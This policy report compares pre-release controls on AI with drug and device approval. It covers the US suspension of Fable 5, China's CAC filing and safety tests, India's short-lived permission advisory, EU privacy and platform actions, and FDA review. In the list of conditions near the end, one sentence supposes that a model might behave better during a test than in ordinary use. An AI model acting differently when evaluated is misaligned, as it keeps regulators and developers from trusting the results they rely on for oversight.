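The government's case for acting this way is largely about speed. Models had become much better at hacking within months, and Congress had not passed a law for reviewing them. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington about Mythos but accepted there was "some truth" in its warnings. Officials could use export powers to act within hours, and the voluntary framework to test models without a general licensing system. The Congressional Research Service accepts that early access could help agencies find vulnerabilities and ways to misuse a model sooner.

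Critics mostly object to how officials choose their targets. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-written a bill on frontier AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest model, without a law or oversight. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, calls the use of existing powers a "backdoor licensing regime". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, called the policy chaotic and pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable 5 was allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China.

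The administration's history with Anthropic makes its motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer argues that without published thresholds, nobody can tell whether the June directive was meant to address safety concerns or to punish a company the administration disliked. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

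A customer brought the first reported court challenge to the directive. Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It said losing Fable 5 threatened its survival because it could not recover ground lost to competitors during the suspension. It asked the judge to strike down the directive and planned to seek a temporary order against its enforcement, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. A week after the suit was filed, the government lifted the controls, which removed the immediate need for such an order.

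Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Bove notes that the company relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. A developer in that position may accept an order it believes it could defeat in court, especially if negotiating will bring its model back sooner than a lawsuit would.

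## What have permission and consultation rules in China, India and Europe done to AI products?

The US government stopped Fable 5 without a law on AI licensing. China has had a general rule since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company usually has to complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. India also briefly asked companies to get permission. European regulators have used privacy and online platform laws to delay AI products.

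### China's filing system

An early draft of the Interim Measures would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before serving the public. The final text requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), meaning services that could spread opinions or move people to act together. That still covers most public chatbots. Article 2, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, limits the rules to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or business tools that the public can't use, so a developer can use a new model internally without filing anything.

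Article 17 requires providers to "conduct security assessments" and complete the procedures for filing their algorithms, according to the English version published by CYRILLA, an online collection of digital-rights law. The article does not mention permission. But companies wait for the filing to be completed before they launch, and the press calls a completed filing an approval. The duty is therefore an approval requirement under the functional definition of a permit that ACUS recommends.

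The company does the first round of testing itself and submits a report on its safety assessment when it files, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a translation of the 2024 document on which the current national standard is based. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing", in which the algorithm goes to the central CAC and the generative service to the CAC's provincial office. An app that only calls a model already on the national list needs just a local registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). For example, a start-up that builds a travel assistant on DeepSeek's model can register locally because DeepSeek has already completed the full filing.

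The first approvals came at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, and several smaller developers opened theirs at about the same time, as soon as they had approval. Baidu had presented Ernie Bot in March and limited it to selected users for the next five months. It may have needed some of that time to improve the product, but the timing of the launches suggests that the regulator set the date.

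The list has grown quickly since. It had 346 services by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and 748 by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 28 February 2026 the total was 796. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 72 for March and April, which brings the total to 868. These figures count only completed filings, so they don't show how strict the regulator is.

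The procedure has also become faster. *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that Beijing officials said in February 2026 that individual guidance had cut the average time from four months to two. Companies had filed 216 large models in the city by then. Two months is still a substantial wait for a new model, though a Chinese developer's main domestic rivals have to wait as well.

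A company that skips the procedure risks losing its product. In July 2026 the CAC said that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin. The figure covers many kinds of violation, some of which may not have involved missing filings, but it suggests that the officials who run the filing system are willing to act against products already on the market.

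### What the Chinese tests measure

The tests follow a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks that a service's training data and answers should avoid. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, harming the national image and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Most of the others concern commercial wrongs, such as revealing trade secrets, or individual rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

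The checks start with the training data. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, the developer samples it at random and may not use it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer samples the data again after collecting it. It also builds a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week.

To test the model, the developer writes at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. The test also uses two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, testers draw 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 285 (95 percent) of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 (5 percent) of those it should answer.

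The second set, the questions that the model should answer, has to cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A developer therefore can't pass by training its model to refuse anything about China's government or history. The model has to discuss these subjects acceptably, which takes more work than blocking them.

These rules very probably change the safeguards on Chinese services, since few companies would maintain a keyword library about subversion for commercial reasons. It is less certain how strictly officials apply the standard. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that the standard's more demanding parts are enforceable, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China.

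The process does little to filter catastrophic risk. The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Some dangerous answers would still fail, because helping someone with a bomb might count as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or producing content that another law prohibits. But the tests examine a model's answers to questions. They do not measure whether it could find and exploit a new software vulnerability, which American and British government testers have tried to measure.

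The pass rate is also poorly suited to rare but severe harms. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could give unacceptable answers to every question in four categories with the minimum of 50 each, 200 in all, and still score 90 percent. The refusal test is stricter, but a model could still pass it after failing every question in a category with the minimum of 20 out of 500, or 4 percent. An average suits a regulator who wants a service to produce little objectionable content. If a single answer could help someone cause mass casualties, the regulator would need a separate limit on failures in that category, probably close to zero.

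The standard does call for developers to check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), audit their code's security and repeat their own safety assessment after important updates. These measures might catch some serious problems. But the filing rules apply to services, so a developer that doesn't offer one to the public can still publish a model's weights without filing.

### Apple's wait in China

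Apple waited much longer than the Beijing average, although it already had AI features on sale elsewhere. It announced Apple Intelligence, a set of tools for writing, editing pictures and summarising messages, in June 2024. The CAC added it to the list of approved services on 15 July 2026, according to *Apple gets approval for iPhone AI in China with Alibaba, Baidu*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Apple had finished adapting the product for China a year earlier.

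The approval process therefore probably accounts for most of that last year. It also explains some of the year before, because Apple had to find Chinese partners and rebuild parts of the product around them. The Chinese version includes Alibaba technology that acts as a kind of filter and is part of the process for approving language model updates with the government. It uses Baidu for search in place of the American version's Google and OpenAI. Earlier in 2026, Apple accidentally switched the features on in China for a few hours without approval, which suggests that something other than unfinished software kept them off Chinese iPhones.

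Approval did not lead to an immediate release either. *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reported the clearance of Alibaba's own models in mid-October. Developers in mainland China got a first test version on 4 November (Global Times, *Apple rolls out beta update with Apple Intelligence for Chinese mainland market*). On 1 December Apple was still testing, with the public version due later that month (快科技, *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来*, 2026). Apple's ordinary software schedule may account for some of these five months. The release also leaves out Siri AI, the new assistant Apple announced in 2026 (凤凰网科技, *iOS 27.3测试版上线*, 2026).

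It is unclear why Apple waited so much longer than a typical Beijing company. Regulators may have had harder questions about a foreign firm with an unfamiliar combination of partners. Apple's features also run partly on the phone, where the standard has extra rules on keyword filters, logs and updates. Politics may have mattered too, since approval came two months after Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, travelled to Beijing with President Trump, but the timing alone does not show that the trip led to the approval. The delay gave Huawei, Xiaomi and other local phone makers time to sell AI features without competition from Apple's.

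### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or unreliable. They also had to label such models as possibly unreliable and report within 15 days on what they had done. A week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister said the answer had broken Indian law.

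The advisory did not say which office would grant permission, what developers had to show or how long a decision would take. Nearly every chatbot is somewhat unreliable and most are still being tested after release, so the advisory, read literally, would have required permission for almost any update. Founders and investors protested that small companies could not work under such a rule. Within days the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and that start-ups did not need permission. Lawyers also questioned whether an advisory could create a licensing system, since neither India's Information Technology Act nor its rules required a licence for AI models.

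On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped both the permission and reporting requirements. Platforms still had to label under-tested models and warn users that answers could be wrong. The ministry most likely retreated because of the protests and the weak legal basis. The first advisory was in force for only 14 days and had no procedure for granting permission, so it had little chance to change a release, although a cautious company might have postponed one while waiting for clarification.

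### What European law requires before launch

Before the AI Act, Europe mainly used its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), against AI products. Article 35 requires an organisation to assess the impact on people's privacy before it uses their personal data in a way that is likely to put them at high risk. Training a chatbot on social media posts, or storing millions of private conversations, can easily count as high-risk. The assessment describes what the organisation will do with the data, why this is necessary, what could go wrong and what safeguards it will use. The organisation normally keeps the assessment on file, so Article 35 alone only requires documentation.

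If the assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the national data protection authority before it starts. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can take six more in complex cases. These periods pause while the authority waits for information.

But the company decides whether the remaining risk is high. If it concludes that its safeguards are good enough, it doesn't have to consult anyone, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that they are. The authority can disagree later and, under Article 58, limit or ban the use of the data, which for a chatbot may amount to closing the service. It keeps this power even if it let the eight weeks pass without replying. Skipping the assessment or the consultation can bring a fine of up to €10 million or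 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is twice as high for breaking the regulation's basic principles.

The Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, they must assess the risks they create for society, and they must do so again before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment doesn't need the European Commission's approval, but the Commission can demand to see it, order interim measures in urgent cases and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

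### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, used the power in Article 58 to order OpenAI to immediately stop using the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, gave out false information about individuals and did not check whether users were children. OpenAI then blocked users in Italy.

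In April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make to get the order lifted. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after four weeks. By then it had published more information about its training data, added a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The Garante also wanted a proper system for verifying age, but let OpenAI introduce it later.

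The Garante issued the order without prior consultation. It could act alone because OpenAI did not yet have an office in the EU. A company with an EU office deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where that office is located. For Google and Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

In December 2024, the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost three years after the ban. By then the changes had long been part of the product. OpenAI's Italian business was small, so it probably did not make the changes just to recover a month of local sales. Other European authorities had begun to coordinate their own inquiries in April 2023, and OpenAI may have wanted to prevent further bans.

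### Bard and Meta AI

Google left the EU out when it opened Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, to some 180 countries in May 2023. It then told the DPC it would launch Bard in the EU in the week of 12 June. The DPC said it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, and Google postponed the launch. Bard launched there on 13 July, about a month later than planned. According to the DPC, Google had by then given users more information and better controls over their data. Google also promised the DPC a report after three months of operation.

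The DPC said publicly that a document was missing. It did not issue an order, and the month's delay did not come from the timetable in Article 36. Google knew what could happen if it launched anyway, since Italy had closed ChatGPT only ten weeks earlier. This may also explain why Google left out the EU in May, before any regulator had objected.

Meta's case lasted longer. The company planned to start training its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe on 26 June 2024. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and the DPC asked Meta to wait on behalf of its European counterparts. Meta agreed on 14 June. It also said it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being because the product would be second-rate without local data.

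The DPC asked the board of European data protection authorities for a common position. In December 2024 the board said a company's "legitimate interest" could justify training on personal data in some cases, depending on the safeguards. Meta AI began appearing in Europe in March 2025, nine months after the pause. Training on Europeans' posts began on 27 May, eleven months later than planned. By then Meta had given people clearer notices, more time to object and a simpler objection form, and had added steps to remove identifying details from the data.

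Meta could hardly have trained on the posts in 2024 without defying its main regulator. But the assistant it launched in March 2025 had not been trained on European users' data, so the regulator's request had not made a launch impossible. Meta evidently decided in 2024 that a weaker product wasn't worth releasing, or that the legal position was too uncertain, and changed its mind before it had the data. So only part of the nine-month delay is clearly due to the regulator.

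The DPC could back its request with court action. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of the data.

### TikTok Lite's rewards

TikTok Lite shows how the Digital Services Act's duty has been applied in practice, although the case concerns an app feature rather than an AI model. In April 2024 TikTok launched the app in France and Spain with a rewards programme. Users earned points by watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for gift cards. The European Commission worried that the programme would be addictive, especially for children.

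On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over the risk assessment it should have made before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings, threatened fines and announced that it intended to suspend the programme throughout the EU. Two days later TikTok suspended it voluntarily. In August the company promised to withdraw it from the EU for good and not to launch a similar one under another name, and the Commission made the promise binding.

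TikTok was required to assess the programme's risks before launch, but it released the programme without submitting an assessment. It withdrew the programme two days after the Commission threatened to suspend it, which suggests that the threat had more effect than the duty. Still, the missing assessment made it easier for the Commission to act. Proving that the rewards made children addicted could have taken years, while establishing that TikTok had not delivered a document on time took only a few days.

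### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

Companies sometimes blame a European law for a delay that no regulator ordered. In June 2026 Apple said it would not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access to certain functions. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* says regulators accepted none of its proposals. One, Trusted System Agent, would have let other companies' assistants use the same phone functions as Siri AI, according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026). Apple wanted to introduce its solution over 18 months and said the Commission's reading of the law would expose users' data.

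The Commission rejected this account. Its spokesman, Regnier, said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because nothing in the law prevents the company from launching new products, according to the Associated Press' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of finding a compliant solution, and that during that time competing assistants would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

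On both accounts, the law attached a condition to Siri AI but did not forbid it, and Apple did not want to meet that condition on the Commission's terms. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reports that the assistant had worked on Macs in the EU since September but was still missing from European iPhones, iPads and watches in early November. The duty to open up covers iOS and iPadOS but not macOS, so this pattern supports Apple's claim that the law affected its decision. It doesn't show whether a safe solution was available sooner. Apple also has a commercial interest in limiting rival assistants' access to its devices and in making Europeans impatient with the law.

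Apple had already blamed the law for postponing several features in 2025, including live translation through its AirPods, according to PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*. The same report says Europe brings in nearly 27 percent of Apple's sales, though that figure covers more than the EU. This suggests that Apple has a lot to lose if customers there start to care about the missing assistant.

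### The duty to consult and the power to stop

The table compares the legal power that each regulator had with what it did.

| Product | Power behind the duty | What the regulator did | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence, China | No launch before filing is complete | Approved it in July 2026 | About a year from finished product to approval |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Ban on using personal data | Ordered a ban | Four weeks offline |
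| Bard, EU | Ban on using personal data | Said it had seen no assessment | About a month |
| Meta AI, EU | Ban on using personal data | Asked for a pause in training | Nine months for the assistant, eleven for training |
| TikTok Lite rewards, EU | Suspension and fines | Threatened suspension | Withdrawn for good |
| Siri AI on iPhones, EU | Fines for shutting out rivals | Rejected Apple's terms | No date set |

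The evidence suggests that the European delays came mainly from regulators' power to stop a product. None came from a company formally consulting a regulator under Article 36 and waiting for its advice. ChatGPT and TikTok Lite launched first and changed when a regulator used or threatened a ban. Google and Meta changed their plans for Bard and Meta AI after informal contact with regulators, and had good reason to expect an order if they refused. India's advisory is consistent with this, since the ministry asked companies to get permission without a clear legal power to punish those that didn't, and soon withdrew the request.

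The duties to assess and consult still made it easier for regulators to use their power to stop products. Regulators could ask for a written assessment and, in TikTok's case, easily show a breach. These cases may also understate the duties' effect on companies before launch, because companies that quietly fixed problems and launched on time would not have made the news.

The regulators obtained changes that match the purposes of their laws. European authorities secured clearer notices, ways to object and the end of a rewards scheme, and China secured filters for political content. There is no sign that these changes made any model less able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the regulators did not ask for that. A regional delay would also give limited protection against such harms. While Italians could not use ChatGPT, people in other countries could, and if the model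 had been more dangerous, they could have used it against targets in Italy.

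## What does the approval of medicines and medical devices show?

China's approval requirement for chatbots is only three years old. The United States has required companies to submit new drugs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1938, so researchers have had decades to measure the effects. The FDA applies weaker rules to many medical devices and food ingredients, so its record also shows what happens when a company can choose an easier route.

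### From the first trial to the pharmacy

A drug company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it. Throughout the review, the burden is on the company to prove that the drug is safe and effective.

The company starts with animal tests, then applies to the FDA to test the drug on people. Trials may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, so this first stage is a notification with a standstill period. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The regulator sees the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail, according to Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*

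The company then submits a new drug application, a huge file of trial results and manufacturing data. FDA staff review this evidence but don't run the trials themselves. They first check that the file is complete enough to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that 73 of 1,180 applications, or 6.2 percent, failed this check.

The FDA aims to decide within ten months, or six for a "priority" drug that offers a significant improvement over existing treatments. It either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" listing the problems that prevent approval. The company can fix them and resubmit, or give up. If the FDA misses its deadline, the company has to keep waiting, whereas under the 1938 law a missed deadline counted as approval.

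An approval can come with conditions, such as a warning on the label or a further trial. The agency can later change the label or take the drug off the market.

### Refusals and delays

A study of the FDA's letters and reviews covered 302 drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them (151) at the first attempt and another 71 after the companies resubmitted, with a median delay of 435 days after the first refusal. It had not approved the other 80 when the study ended.

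These refusals changed what companies sold and when, because a company that has paid for years of trials and applied for approval wants to sell the drug. At $10 million a day, a 435-day delay would cost the hypothetical AI developer from earlier sections $4.35 billion, almost three times its maximum fine under the EU's AI Act.

The FDA often refused drugs because the evidence was inadequate. In 24 of the 151 unsuccessful first applications, the right dose was uncertain. In 20, the trials had measured outcomes that didn't adequately show a benefit to patients. The agency didn't have to prove that any of these drugs was harmful. California's attorney general, by contrast, could not hold back an AI model on the grounds that its developer had tested it badly.

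The pattern was similar in the 2018–2022 funding cycle, when 37 percent of drugs and biologics (medicines made from living material) received a complete response letter, according to an analysis by the consultancy Avalere Health cited in RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters*. This group is broader than the earlier one, so the lower figure doesn't mean the FDA has become more lenient.

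Counting only formal refusals understates how often medicines fail to win approval. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers 272 new active substances that Health Canada considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. The regulator approved 257. In 13 of the other 15 cases, the company withdrew its application, usually after officials had found gaps in the data that would have ruled out approval.

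Outsiders also learn little about why the FDA turns down an application. In the study of incomplete applications, applicants publicly disclosed at least one of the FDA's reasons for only 11 of the 103 letters. In 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, known as complete response letters, and said it would release new ones promptly. It suspended the releases in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company filed a petition, and resumed them in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*.

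### Decisions just before a deadline

In the 1970s and 1980s, the FDA faced no effective deadline for reviewing drugs. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by set deadlines. No law requires it to meet these deadlines, but it risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it misses too many (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

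The deadlines also changed the timing of officials' decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and their colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline for priority drugs applied, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, the approval rate in the sixth month had been unusually low.

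Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether these last-minute approvals were less safe. They counted drugs that the FDA later withdrew or that received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Carpenter published corrected figures after the FDA pointed out errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had one of these problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14 percent and 3 percent.

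The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result. Difficult drugs might also take longer to review and cause more problems later, even if nobody rushes. To help account for this, the 2012 study adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. In its sample of 337 drugs, approval in the last two months before a deadline was still associated with 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons.

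FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and his co-authors Schick and Lanthier argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study omitted obvious explanations and contained data errors. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief at the time of the 2008 study, said the agency would not approve a drug that wasn't ready and could always refuse one whose safety was in question, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

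Other evidence comes from informal deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. December accounts for 15 percent of US approvals, about twice the average for other months. Drugs approved just before these dates later had significantly more serious side effects, including deaths. A long review may mean that a drug is hard to judge, but an approaching holiday is less likely to, so haste is a more plausible explanation for these side effects.

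Together, the studies suggest that deadlines can reduce the quality of review, though the size of the effect is disputed. An AI regulator with only 30 days would face similar pressure. Woodcock's staff could refuse a drug for lack of proof, but AI officials could not simply do the same if a model could go on sale when time ran out, as De Mooy proposes.

### Promises made at approval

The FDA has less influence over a company once its drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. The companies that made these drugs had agreed to do 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had completed 26 and submitted another 8 for review. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* found that companies had delayed 65 of the 137 studies in children that the FDA required when it approved new drugs between 2015 and 2019.

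These companies had done the much larger trials needed for approval, so the follow-up was probably slow because they could already sell their drugs, not because they lacked scientific ability. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws the same contrast with technology companies, which it says often budget for regulatory fines each year. A regulator will therefore find it easier to get a particular test of an AI model before release than after.

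### What the 1962 law cost

Data on delays and refusals don't cover drugs that companies never developed. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate that loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The 1962 law had required proof that a drug is effective as well as safe, and had given the FDA extensive powers over clinical trials. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

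Peltzman built a statistical model from data for 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He attributed the shortfall from that projection to the law. He found that the value patients lost on effective drugs that never appeared was much larger than the money they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He estimated that the net effect was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

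The weakest part of this argument is the projection. The FDA and others blamed the decline on a shortage of promising research opportunities, which would have reduced the number of new drugs under any law. Part of the fall may have come before 1962, since companies were introducing more than 50 such drugs a year at the end of the 1950s. Critics of the law replied that innovation had fallen much more sharply in the United States than elsewhere. Other economists compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from worldwide trends. This is a better method than projecting from a single country's past, though British regulation was changing too.

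A second problem is that Peltzman inferred the benefits of drugs mainly from what people bought, supplemented by expert opinion. This works well if doctors and patients soon learn which drugs are worthwhile, but badly if a drug has a rare side effect that no single doctor sees often enough to recognise. Simply counting new drugs gives a minor variation on an existing pill the same weight as a cure for a fatal disease.

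According to an essay hosted by the Cato Institute, some people think the FDA approves drugs too readily, others think it rejects them too readily, and there is no obvious way to decide who is right. More recent work at least shows that the harm from waiting varies greatly. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. A waiting period that is reasonable for a slightly better painkiller can be far too long for a vaccine in a pandemic. An AI model that helps defenders fix software flaws may also be worth releasing quickly.

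Peltzman's study is good evidence that an approval requirement can constrain companies long before anyone files an application. But the law he studied introduced several changes at once, so his estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the FDA's power to refuse approval.

### Easier routes to market

The FDA reserves its full approval process for the riskiest medical devices, such as many implants. For most other devices that need review, a company can use the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this, but the company must still wait for the FDA's clearance.

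Comparing a new device with an older one can become less meaningful over time, because the FDA may have cleared the older device for its resemblance to a still older one. A similar rule for AI might let a developer release any model that was only slightly more dangerous than an existing one. If risk could be measured and each new model were 5 percent riskier than the last, then after ten steps the newest model would be 63 percent riskier than the first.

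Recall counts alone can't show that the FDA's 510(k) clearance route is too weak, though they are the usual evidence for that claim. Between 2005 and 2009, most of the devices in the agency's most serious category of recalls had come through 510(k), but this route also handles far more devices than full approval does. Suppose the agency cleared 3,000 devices and fully approved 50, then recalled 60 of the cleared devices and 5 of the approved ones. Cleared devices would make up 92 percent of the recalls, although their recall rate would be 2 percent, against 10 percent for approved devices. The higher rate wouldn't show that full approval was worse, because the devices that go through it, such as implants, are more dangerous to begin with. A useful comparison would need similar devices that had gone through different routes.

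Food ingredients have had an even easier route. A new additive normally needs the FDA's approval, but the law exempts ingredients that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, a category known as GRAS. The FDA has long let companies decide whether an ingredient qualifies without notifying the agency. A company that does notify the FDA can withdraw its notice if the agency asks difficult questions, and the ingredient may remain on sale unless the agency takes action against it.

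The table compares these routes by what the company must show and what happens if the FDA doesn't respond.

| Step | What the company must show | If the FDA doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Starting human trials of a drug | The trial won't expose people to unreasonable risk | Trials may begin after 30 days |
| Selling a new drug | It is safe and effective | The company must wait |
| Selling a high-risk device | It is reasonably safe and effective | The company must wait |
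| Selling a device through 510(k) | It is equivalent to an older device | The company must wait |
| Selling a GRAS ingredient | Experts generally recognise it as safe | The company may sell |

Voluntary AI testing in the United States resembles GRAS notification, because a developer can release a model without submitting it for testing. GRAS also shows how an exemption can weaken a strong rule. A company that wants to avoid review has a reason to call its ingredient "generally recognized as safe", and the FDA can't easily check ingredients it doesn't know about.

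### Approving changes in advance

Software creates a further difficulty for device regulators because its makers often want to change it after approval. By May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe*. A significant change to a device normally needs a new review, but the maker of an AI-based device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks the changes could create. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application.

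Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in X-rays. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided each version finds at least 95 percent of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not let the company sell the software for diagnosing pneumonia.

A frontier developer could use a similar plan for a faster version of a model or a better filter. Such a plan is less suitable for training that makes a model more capable in general, because the developer may not know in advance which abilities the model will gain. The developer of the X-ray software can test tumour detection because it knows what the product is supposed to do.

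### Does drug approval suit frontier AI?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval. Each makes the other more effective. Companies follow the FDA's rules for trials because they need the results for approval, and the results give the agency a basis for its decision. Most of the cost comes from the trials rather than the agency's deliberations.

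One incentive in drug approval should carry over to AI. Drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so even a company with several successful drugs wants the FDA to trust it when it submits the next one. AI developers replace their leading models even more quickly, so a developer that misled a regulator about one model could, within months, face a slower review of the next.

Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about several other conditions:

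- **A stable product.** Every tablet of an approved drug contains the same molecule, so doctors can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. Users and businesses can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either may change its risks. A regulator would have to decide which changes count as a new model.
- **A defined use.** A company applies to sell a drug for a particular disease. People use the same frontier model for programming, medical questions and countless other tasks, so no set of trials can cover them all.
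- **A measurable outcome.** Scientists have studied drug-related liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability. Nobody has comparable data for AI catastrophes that have never happened. Tests may also miss dangers their designers haven't imagined, as bank stress tests did before 2008 when they left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might even behave better during a test than in ordinary use.
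- **A regulator that can see and check the tests.** US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Carpenter and Ezell found no similar oversight of AI developers, who share limited and inconsistent information about their models.

AI models can also be dangerous before they are released. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without harming anyone, but a model that fails its tests can still be stolen or used by its developer's own staff. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some models would need approval before training. They add that a regulator must be able to find unapproved models, which might be possible while training requires huge data centres, but would be harder if small companies or developers abroad could train models cheaply.

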